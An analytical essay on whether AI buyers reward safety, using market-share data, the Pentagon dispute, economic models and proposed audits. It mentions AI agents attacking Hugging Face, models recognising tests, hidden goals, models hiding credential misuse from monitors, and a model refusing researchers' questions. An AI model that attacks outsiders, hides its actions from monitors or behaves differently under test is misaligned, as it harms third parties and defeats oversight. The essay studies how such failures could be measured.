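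Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare sellers, though. Suppose a careful developer's models have a serious incident in 10 percent of years and a careless one's in 40 percent. If the careful developer discloses 90 percent of its incidents and the careless one 20 percent, the public will hear of an incident at the careful developer in 9 percent of years and at the careless one in 8 percent. A customer who avoided companies with disclosed incidents would slightly favor the careless one. Incidents that victims disclose are more informative, because the seller can't filter them. Hugging Face announced the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

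Disclosure can also change what developers work on. OpenAI says it turned its long-running model's failures into new tests, and that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. Outsiders can't verify this claim, but it fits the earlier model of two kinds of effort, in which a developer works harder on a quality once others can see it.

### Falling, flat or unmeasured

The kinds of bad behavior that developers test for have mostly become rarer, and the honeypot results suggest that part of the improvement is real. No comparable evidence shows that models' hidden quality is falling in general. The incidents do not show a decline, because agents had far more work and wider access in 2026 than in 2025, and companies looked harder for failures. It is unknown whether the qualities that matter most are improving or worsening, such as what a model would do with valuable access when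 it was sure nobody was testing it. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the best available method for finding out, but OpenAI published it only in November 2026, and it covers one kind of behavior.

The four companies with the highest overall grades all weakened their commitments, which looks more like unraveling. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, so only the better ones had a promise worth weakening. None of the four has left the market. They could still count as good sellers who cut their quality, which is also a sign of unraveling, but a lemons market unravels because buyers can't see quality, and anyone could read Anthropic's new policy on the day it took effect.

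A pledge to pause is closer to a warranty. It is less of a burden for a careful developer than for a careless one, which would more often reach the danger levels with its safeguards unfinished and have to stop. While such pledges were firm, they helped customers tell the two apart. A pledge that lapses when a rival gets ahead puts very little burden on a careless developer, so customers learn less from it about which kind of developer made it.

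The condition in Anthropic's new policy concerns its lead over competitors, not what customers will pay, and OpenAI's conditions also concern competitors. Racing between developers explains these conditions better than adverse selection does, though a developer whose customers paid well for safety could more easily afford to keep its promise.

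## Whether buyers reward safer developers

If buyers cannot see an aspect of quality, a developer that invests in it bears a cost that its rivals avoid and should lose business to them. Anthropic is a good test of this prediction because it had the best overall grade in both the first and latest editions of the AI Safety Index. It gained business in 2026, but if customers chose it for its coding ability, they were not rewarding safety, and Anthropic will do well only as long as its coding lead lasts.

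### Market share and revenue

Ramp, a company that handles card payments and invoices for businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share of its US customers that pay each AI developer. In October 2026, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent OpenAI and 6.3 percent SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). In January, Anthropic's share was 19.5 percent and OpenAI's was 35.9 percent (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*).

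| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% | Pentagon breaks with Anthropic on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Complaints about Claude Code begin to spread |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
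| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, pauses some training |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

The jump between April and May is mostly an artifact of a change in method. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a new way of matching payments to developers and reported that Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1. If it used the new method for both months, Anthropic had 38.5 percent in April and OpenAI 39.6, so Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, not in April as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported.

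The index counts a business as a developer's customer if it pays that developer anything during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. In October, 56.8 percent of them bought some AI product, so at least 28.6 percent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or half of those that bought any AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company moved most of its work from one developer to the other for safety reasons but kept a few subscriptions, the index would not show the change.

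Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its share. The company reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These numbers come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. They deserve more trust than numbers in a press release because a company can be sued over false statements in such a filing. The third-quarter revenue is equivalent to a run rate of about $68 billion a year, compared with $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September.

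Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much as they did then. Customers who buy more after a year are responding to something they learned by using the product. That fits an experience quality, such as how well a model writes code, much better than a credence quality, which customers can't judge even after using the product.

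### Why a match with safety grades proves little

Anthropic leads OpenAI in both Ramp's index and the AI Safety Index, but two rankings of two companies would agree half the time by chance. The indexes disagree about the smaller sellers. SpaceXAI, which the AI Safety Index grades as xAI, got an F in July. Ramp put its share below 2 percent in February and at 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian describes it as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Google got a C, but only 4.7 percent of businesses paid it in February. That figure understates Google's use compared with the others, because many companies get its Gemini models free with their office software.

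The timing of Anthropic's growth doesn't fit the idea that buyers reward safety either. Anthropic had a better safety grade than OpenAI at the end of 2024, but in early 2025 only about one business in 25 on Ramp paid for its products. Its sales took off a year later, when both companies had a C+. Its share rose fastest in March 2026, the month after it weakened its pledge to pause development.

Coding explains the timing better. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Anthropic's share kept rising through the spring despite the frequent outages and usage limits that VentureBeat reported. Its growth then slowed from 146 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, while its safety grade stayed the same. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to relative quality. Users disliked several of Anthropic's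 new models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Seasonal effects may also have contributed.

Anthropic's prospectus similarly states that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, Financial Express reports. Companies list many risks in such documents, so one warning means little. But thezvi, who read the first version of the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If its managers believed that safety was a major reason customers buy, they would have had good reason to tell investors.

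Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In a sample of 85,000, that is about 850 companies, mostly venture-funded firms in technology, finance and technical services. These firms are well placed to test the code a model writes. Whether developers earn anything from safety depends largely on whether these companies ask for it.

### Prices and the missing safety premium

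Buyers pay more for Anthropic's products than for rivals with similar test scores. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that in February Anthropic won about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time, even though OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Claude Code and arguably better on some benchmarks. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become "cool". After a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, a senator and a pop star had announced that they were using Claude.

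A reputation for responsibility may account for some of this premium. But Claude Code may also have been better at coding in ways that benchmarks miss, or engineers may have recommended what they already knew. The price difference doesn't measure willingness to pay for safety, because the two products differ in other ways that buyers care about and buyers don't know which is safer.

Businesses limit what they will pay even for quality they can see. Fable 5, which Kharazian called the best model yet released, cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that in its first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Businesses spent about 75 percent as much on Fable 5 as on Sol, which bought them about three eighths as many tokens because the price was double. If businesses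 are reluctant to pay double for the best measured performance, they are unlikely to pay much for a safety advantage they cannot measure.

Price competition has since intensified. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68, partly because both companies cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Falling prices leave less money for work that customers do not notice.

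Surveys also suggest that corporate buyers care about cost. Big Technology cites a study by the research firm Gartner in which 51 percent of chief information officers expected AI to raise the total cost of owning technology, and only 13 percent thought their organization had gained significant value from AI. Neither question measured how much they valued safety. A survey that did would still be weak evidence, because respondents can say they value safety without paying for it. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues avoids that problem by using real payoffs, but it fixed the price of every AI system, so it cannot show how much more people would pay for a better one.

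### What customers did after the Hugging Face attack

Incidents offer another way to separate safety from coding ability, because they can quickly change a developer's reputation without changing how well its models write code. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, customers who cared about safety had a new reason to leave. According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), OpenAI's share was 39.5 percent in June, 39.7 percent in July and 39.8 percent in August. In September it rose by 0.8 points, its largest gain since Ramp changed its method, while Anthropic's share hardly moved.

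If even 425 of the 85,000 businesses had stopped paying OpenAI without others taking their place, its share would have dropped by half a point. So businesses did not leave in large numbers, though some may have reduced their use without canceling or been bound by contracts. In October, after OpenAI had paused some of its training and shelved a model over safety concerns, businesses spent 2.1 percent more on its tokens than in September and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's. Astra had gone on sale in between, and may have attracted enough spending to hide a loss of other business.

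Customers might have stayed even if they cared about safety. The attack harmed Hugging Face, not OpenAI's customers, and many customers would have had no reason to expect an agent to attack them. Others may have thought rivals' agents behaved no better. OpenAI suffered no visible commercial penalty for one of the most widely reported failures of the year.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the clearest case of a customer reacting to a developer's limits, the customer left because of them. The U.S. Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies in July 2025 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In later negotiations, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which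 it considered current models too unreliable.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That designation lets the government bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Kahn (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI had a deal to supply models for classified systems. By May the department had reached such agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies, but not with Anthropic.

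The courts have split on the designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge called one "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during a real operation, and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have bad intentions. Anthropic is contesting the ruling.

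The customer could read the limits in the contract, so this is not a lemons problem. The two sides disagreed about what a good product should do, and the department regarded a safeguard as a defect. One part of the ruling does concern hidden quality. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court noted that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it later. A customer who fears such changes will value any model less if its developer keeps control of it, even if the developer would use that control only to fix dangerous faults.

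Anthropic's growth in early 2026 is not good evidence that the dispute won it more customers than it lost, although some commentators think it did. Quartz called the disruption good for business and pointed to a run rate that reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $20 billion by early March, but nearly all of that rise came before the designation. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that Anthropic's share rose by 6.3 points in March and concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". But the share had already risen by 2.8 points in January and 4.9 in February. If the monthly gain had kept growing at that pace, it would have been about 7 points in March without any dispute.

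The dispute did not stop Anthropic's growth, but the data cannot show whether the dispute helped. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 3 percent of that rise. A few customers who admired Anthropic's stand could have made up the loss without noticeably changing total revenue. Any revenue lost from contractors that dropped Claude to protect their government work could be just as hard to detect.

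The designation may also affect how other developers behave. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also linked the designation to Anthropic's restrictions. On November 20 he told CNBC that the company's products were a risk because its terms ruled out uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

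### When business customers would pay for safer models

Economic theory gives a reason to expect buyers to reward safety to some extent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays penalties.

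1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Each unit a firm sells costs it a + b/Nᵝ, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents add when safety training is scarce, and N is the amount of safety training behind the firm's version of the model. If β is 1, doubling N halves the cost of accidents. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own safety data, n is the developer's, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The developer's data count for less because they are less specific to the firm's work. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own.

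A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit. The table is calculated from Tsoy's formulas, with β at 1 and the firms' products halfway between unrelated and identical. The level that each of two competing firms would choose is set at 100. The calculation assumes that the developer's own training does not already provide more safety than the firms want.

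| Competing firms | Safety training behind each firm's model | Level that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten firms, competition produces twice as much safety training as collusion would. But the level under competition still falls from 100 to 67 as firms enter, because each firm sells less and so earns less from any improvement.

In the basic version of the model, the developer bears none of the accident costs. It gains from safety because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that saves them money. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $30 and is worth $10 to each of five firms. If the developer and each firm have equal bargaining power and agree on a flat fee, the developer gets $25, half of the total benefit, and loses $5 by doing the training. Together, the firms would pay it to go ahead, but each negotiates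 alone. Fees per token, the usual arrangement for API customers, would bring in only about $21, because they also discourage use of the AI model.

Customer service is the natural place to look for this effect, since customers see what a company's chatbot says. Kharazian found that customer success and support teams accounted for 13.3 percent of classified AI spending in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. He expects them to prefer cheap, fast models to the most capable ones. That would be consistent with Tsoy's model if the cheap AI models make few embarrassing mistakes. If support teams chose cheap models that made more of them, it would suggest that the savings from safety are smaller than Tsoy's model implies, or that the teams can't tell which AI models make fewer mistakes.

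### Why the model does not extend to hidden goals

The firms in Tsoy's game know how much safety training the developer has done before they bargain over the fee. If they could not find out, they would offer the same fee whatever the developer did. In the example, the developer would spend $30 and get nothing back. If firms recognized a third of the improvement, the developer would get about $8. The firms could still do their own safety training, but they would have to know which faults to train against. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice, but it cannot easily find out what a model would do with access to the company's accounts and no sign that it was being monitored.

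Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, which become predictably rarer as training data grow, and excludes catastrophic risks. Nobody has shown that hidden goals become rarer at a similarly steady rate, and customers would learn about them very slowly. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a customer a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, which a large company would gladly pay to avoid. But among 1,000 such customers, one would suffer the loss about every ten years. A rival model with three times the risk would cause one about every three years, and developers would have replaced both models long before anyone could tell which was safer.

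Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm to outsiders, because an attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, would hurt the developer only through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents would raise safety investment, but that strict safety requirements could make a developer leave the market.

Tsoy's main analysis models a single developer, so it cannot show whether a careful developer would outcompete a careless one. It does explain why a developer might earn something from preventing errors when customers can observe them and pay for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell to such customers, and each can profit from a polite and accurate chatbot. Neither would earn more from these customers by removing a goal from its model that they could not detect.

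## What data could show unraveling, and how to collect them

The record of 2026 cannot show whether buyers reward safer developers, because too much else changed at the same time. Economists studying used cars and car insurance had a similar problem, and they dealt with it by finding comparisons in which hidden quality would produce a pattern that ordinary competition would not.

### How economists tested other markets

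The most direct method compares goods that change hands with goods that owners keep. Bond (1982) applied it to pickup trucks, using the Truck Inventory and Use Survey, part of the U.S. Census of Transportation. According to *Lemons In The Used Car Market*, Bond used the frequency of maintenance to test whether traded trucks were worse on average than other trucks. Emons and Sheldon (2002) report in *The Market for Used Cars* that, after allowing for age and mileage, Bond found no difference among trucks less than ten years old, but older trucks that had changed hands recently needed more repairs.

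Emons and Sheldon point out that a surplus of bad trucks on the market does not prove that buyers were fooled, because some buyers may knowingly choose a truck in poor shape for its low price. Their own study of 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City therefore tested sellers and buyers separately. Official safety inspections showed that cars in private sales were 27 percent more likely to have a defect than a randomly chosen car with the same characteristics, while cars sold by dealers were 10 percent less likely. Registration records showed that owners became less likely to resell a car the longer they had owned it, which is consistent with buyers discovering defects early and reselling the car.

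Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, looked at prices instead. New-car dealers have little use for old trade-ins, so they send many of them to wholesale auctions, good and bad alike. Dealers who sell only used cars can sell old cars on their own lots, so they have more reason to send just the bad ones. If bidders cannot judge a car's quality, they should pay more for an old one from a new-car dealer.

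In a survey, new-car dealers said they sold about 55 percent of their 1984 trade-ins wholesale, compared with 28 percent for used-car dealers. Genesove then recorded the winning bids on 893 cars at an auction in the summer of 1989. New-car dealers got 17 percent more than used-car dealers for 1984 cars, the oldest in the sample, but no significant premium on 1985 cars, although the survey results had implied one there too. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in nine, and Genesove called the evidence weak.

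Bidders at that auction saw each car up close for about a minute and a half and could not test the brakes. An arbitrator dealt only with the worst deceptions. Genesove cites an earlier comparison of two Chicago auctions five miles apart, where prices were 3 percent higher at the auction whose arbitrator covered more defects.

In the theoretical model of *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (Lizzeri and Hendel, 1999), the used-car market never shuts down, but unreliable brands lose value faster and trade less often. *Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this result. A steep fall in price points to lemons if there are few sales, and to ordinary wear if there are many.

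Blundell and colleagues applied a related model to Danish records of car ownership, income and wealth from 1992 to 2009. They estimate that an owner who sells after one year loses 12 percent of the original price because buyers can't observe the car's quality, on top of 19 percent for expected wear. After two years, the loss from hidden quality is 6 percent. The market survives partly because people who lose income sell good cars too. A rough counterpart in AI is developers that keep selling good models at a loss because investors cover the difference.

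The standard test in insurance is whether people who buy more cover have more accidents. Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, stresses that the comparison must be among customers who look identical to the insurer, because the insurer already charges for whatever it can see. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, ran the test on French contracts and accidents, concentrating on drivers with less than three years' experience, and found no sign of hidden differences in risk. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, a later study of French data by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, did find that cover and risk rise together. Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2012) found that the result in Germany depended on the level of cover and the type of risk.

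Lemons effects thus appeared mainly where buyers had little chance to inspect and no professional had done it for them. They were weak or absent where dealers had checked the cars or where insurers knew a lot about each driver. But a test needs more than limited inspection to detect these effects. Although Genesove's bidders had just as little time with cars from 1987 and 1988, both types of dealer sent similar shares of those cars to auction, so the two types' prices were unlikely to differ. A study of AI likewise needs sellers that differ in their reasons to cut hidden quality.

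### Five studies, from easiest to hardest

| Study | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit of hosts | Answers from randomly chosen endpoints, a trusted copy of each model, prices, dates of entry and exit | Anyone can buy the answers and download the weights; OpenRouter publishes the prices |
| Usage and prices after an incident | Daily usage and price of each model, dates of disclosures | OpenRouter for its own customers; developers for everyone else |
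| Fixed test of hidden failures | Unpublished tasks, access to every release, market shares | An independent tester would have to write the tasks; developers control access |
| Price regression | Prices, capability scores, an audited safety score | The first two are public; the safety score barely exists |
| Buyers who test against buyers who do not | Each customer's tests, choices and results | Resellers, cloud companies and the customers themselves |

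### Auditing hosts every quarter

Data collection would start with hosts of open-weight models because there are dozens of them, and auditors can already use statistical tests to compare each host's answers with those of a trusted copy. Each quarter an auditor would draw a random sample from all listed endpoints and test them through ordinary customer accounts, so that hosts could not give the auditor special treatment. The sample would be random because an audit of popular services cannot show how common substitution is. Three months later the auditor would record which hosts had left the market, changed their prices or begun to serve a compressed copy.

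If the market is unraveling, hosts that ran the full model should leave or start compressing more often than altered hosts with similar prices and speed. If the altered hosts lose customers and close first, the market is correcting itself. Suppose 20 percent of the full-model hosts and 10 percent of the altered ones leave in a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the auditor would have to follow about 200 hosts of each kind. OpenRouter had 90 hosts at the end of 2025, so the study would take several years. Counting endpoints instead of hosts would help less than the larger sample suggests, because a host that compresses one model probably compresses others.

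A reseller could learn more, and faster, by recreating the comparison between the two Chicago auctions. It could audit every host for a randomly chosen half of its models and leave the rest unaudited. If hosts that run the full weights then raise their prices or win customers on the audited models only, buyers had been discounting those hosts because they could not tell which ones ran the full weights. If nothing changes, buyers either already knew or did not care.

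Hosts also leave for reasons unrelated to hidden quality, such as expensive chips. Audits still miss some cases where a host substitutes a model closely related to the advertised one. If audits miss half of the substitutions, many cheating hosts will be counted as faithful, and the two groups will look more alike than they are.

Exits are far less informative among developers of frontier models, because there are so few developers. If one of five left at random, it would be the best one a fifth of the time. Even if the two best of seven left, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

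### Usage and prices after an incident

Researchers can look for signs of a lemons market in daily usage after bad news about one developer, especially usage for work that customers find hard to check. If buyers cannot tell developers apart, the news should make them think worse of all of them, and the careful ones should lose sales or have to charge less. In a market where reputations work, business should instead move from the developer at fault to the others.

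Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, shows how to do this with OpenRouter's public pages. He tracked daily use around three model releases in early 2025 and found that each new model's usage jumped and then settled within weeks. Studying an incident might therefore take only a month or two of data on either side. Demirer and colleagues report that the pages show only the last 90 days of usage, so a researcher has to save them regularly or rely on archived copies.

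The calculation compares the change at the affected developer with the change elsewhere. If its daily tokens rise from 100 to 103 while everyone else's rise from 100 to 110, the incident appears to have reduced its usage by 7. But this overstates the loss if some of the customers who left went to the other developers, as they may have. In a market that is not growing, if 3 of the developer's 100 tokens move to an equally large rival, the developer falls to 97 and the rival rises to 103, so the calculation gives a loss of 6 when the actual loss is 3.

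Open-weight models may be a better comparison. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates that when a product's price changes, customers switch within the open or closed group about 15 times as readily as between the two groups. If customers react to incidents in the same way, few who leave a closed developer would switch to an open-weight model. Open-weight use would then show roughly how the market would have grown without the incident, as long as no popular open-weight model came out in the same weeks.

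Fradkin notes that this kind of study assumes that nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time, and that the event itself does not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. The first assumption often fails in AI. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so only the weeks in between are usable. To test an apparent effect, a researcher can repeat the calculation for dates on which nothing notable happened. If one in five of those dates shows a drop as large as the one after the incident, that drop is weak evidence of an effect.

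Prices will react more slowly than usage, because developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch. The launch price of the next model is a better measure, but it may come months later and will also reflect that model's greater capability.

### A fixed test of hidden failures

An independent tester could write tasks in which a model could do harm that an ordinary customer would not notice, such as falsifying a record or using a password it found by accident. The tester would keep the tasks secret and run the same ones on every release from every major developer.

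The number of tasks depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. Suppose the failure rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, the number of tasks per release is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and 0.84 from the chance of detection. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and the squared difference is 0.0009. Then n is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,060.

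These have to be independent tasks. If the tester writes ten versions of each scenario, a model that fails one version will probably fail others too, so the ten versions give less information than ten separate tasks. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between versions, the tester needs 2.8 times as many runs, or nearly 3,000.

The test should stay the same for years, because comparisons between consecutive releases can all miss a slow decline. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 6 to 7 to 8 percent over four releases, a test with 1,060 tasks has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting any single one-point increase, but an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first release and the fourth.

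Testing for unraveling requires data on market shares as well as failure rates, because the average failure rate can rise for different reasons. Suppose two developers share the market equally and their models fail on 5 and 10 percent of tasks, so the average customer faces a failure rate of 7.5 percent. If the better developer's share falls to 30 percent, the average rises to 8.5 percent although neither model has changed, as adverse selection would produce. If the shares stay equal and each model's failure rate rises by one percentage point, the average also rises to 8.5 percent, but the cause is more likely to be reduced effort. If the average fell while the better developer held or gained share, that would count against unraveling.

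Failure rates can also rise because models become more capable. Suppose an old model completes half of its tasks and misuses its access in a tenth of those, while a new one completes 80 percent and also misuses its access in a tenth. The failure rate rises from 5 to 8 percent of all tasks only because the new model gets far enough to do harm more often. The increase is a danger to customers, but it does not mean that the developer has become less careful, so the tester should also report failures per completed task.

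Models that recognize tests can cause the opposite error, because a release that recognizes more of the tasks may seem better than the previous one when it is worse. Testers could reduce this error by building tasks from records of real work and comparing the results with failures in actual use, but only the developers hold those records. Developers also receive every task a tester sends to their models, so the tester would need their agreement not to store the tasks or train on them.

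### Whether prices reflect hidden quality

With an independent safety score for each model, a researcher could test whether buyers pay for safety. The simplest regression is

log price = a + b × capability + c × safety + error

where c measures how much more buyers pay for a safer model of equal capability. If c is 0.02 per point, a model that is ten points safer costs about 22 percent more. A positive and stable c would count against unraveling. If c shrinks while the measured differences in safety stay the same, buyers are treating safe and unsafe models more alike, and the developers of safe ones have less reason to continue.

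Lisk studied 53 models from 11 developers over 27 weeks and found that changes in the price of a given model made up only about 0.02 percent of all price variation, so the regression would have to rely almost entirely on differences between models. Safety practices probably differ more between developers than between models of the same developer. To be statistically significant at the 5 percent level with one score for each of 11 developers, safety would have to explain about 40 percent of the price differences that remain after controlling for capability. Even then, the result could arise because customers like a brand for some other reason.

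Lisk got more variation by grouping each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, which raised the share of variation from price changes over time to about 23 percent. But the average price of a group also falls when customers move to its cheaper models, so the gain is smaller than it looks.

According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Adverse selection is overrated* (2006), an economist used a million dealer sales to estimate adverse selection in used cars. Because adverse selection and the ordinary sorting of cars by condition both make prices fall faster, the study measured their combined effect and treated it as an upper limit on adverse selection. A researcher could likewise treat the price gap between equally capable models as an upper limit on what buyers pay for safety. If the gap is small, buyers cannot be paying much for safety, unless the safer model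 has some other drawback that holds its price down.

Comparing hosts of the same open-weight model holds capability and model brand constant, and their prices change over time. Demirer and colleagues used daily price changes to estimate that a host that raises its price by 10 percent loses slightly more than 10 percent of its tokens, at least in the short run. A host with better quality could therefore raise its price a little without losing most of its business. If audits showed that hosts running the full weights could not charge more than hosts running undisclosed compressed copies, the lemons explanation for their low prices would be much stronger.

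### Buyers who test and buyers who do not

The hardest study to arrange would compare customers who test the service they buy with customers who do not. Resellers and cloud companies know which customers switch and when but do not publish this, and only the customers know whether they run tests.

Following Chiappori's rule, a study should compare customers who look alike to sellers, with the same model, price and volume. Even then, a correlation would be hard to interpret. In insurance, cautious drivers may choose less cover, or having less cover may make drivers more cautious. In AI, customers who test may find better hosts, or hosts may take more care with customers who are likely to complain. Customers who test may also have better engineers.

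A randomized trial would remove most of these doubts. Researchers could give a free testing kit to a random half of a group of firms that have never tested their hosts, then check a year later which model each firm is getting. If 85 percent of the firms with the kit were getting the full model, against 70 percent of the rest, about 120 firms in each half would be enough to detect the difference. Such a difference would show that hidden quality differs and that testing helps firms get the full model.

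If the market is unraveling, the gap should also widen as bad hosts become more common. If the shares fell to 80 and 60 percent the next year, the gap would grow from 15 to 20 points, and detecting that growth would take about 2,300 firms in each half. Most firms without the kit might never learn that anything was wrong, so the researchers would have to run the audits themselves rather than rely on surveys.

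Resellers could also use their records to repeat the Swiss test of what buyers know. If customers discover a host's faults by using it, they should be most likely to leave in the early weeks and less likely later. But restless customers also leave early, whatever the quality, so researchers should compare hosts that passed an audit with hosts that failed. If customers leave both groups at the same rate, they are not detecting the difference. That would be a bad sign for the hosts that passed, unless the difference is too small to matter.

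### Failures too rare to count

All of these studies get harder as failures get rarer. If a failure is ten times rarer, detecting the same proportional rise in its rate takes about ten times as many tasks.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Independent tasks per release |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 11,300 |
| 0.05% | 0.08% | 113,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 57 million |

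A model that never fails in 1,060 tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.28 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that could mean up to 2,800 hidden failures daily. Testers are unlikely to write 57 million independent tasks for one release, and tasks written with the help of models would probably be repetitive.

Market data would not fill the gap. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in 100 million tasks and handles a million a day. A catastrophe would happen every 100 days on average, but there is about a 30 percent chance that none happens in the model's first four months, by which time its developer may have replaced it. Buyers pay less for a risky model only if they suspect the risk, so until a catastrophe happened, the model's sales and price would probably look the same as those of a model that could never cause one.

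Testers could count events that are more common than serious failures and can lead to them, such as attempts to get around a block or use someone else's credentials. If one such attempt in 1,000 leads to serious harm, counting attempts gives testers 1,000 times as many events to analyze. Developers record many of these attempts in their monitoring systems and could give an auditor the totals, along with the number of tasks. The count would mislead if a model learned to make fewer but more successful attempts, or to hide them from the monitor. The auditor would therefore also have to test the monitor with planted attempts.
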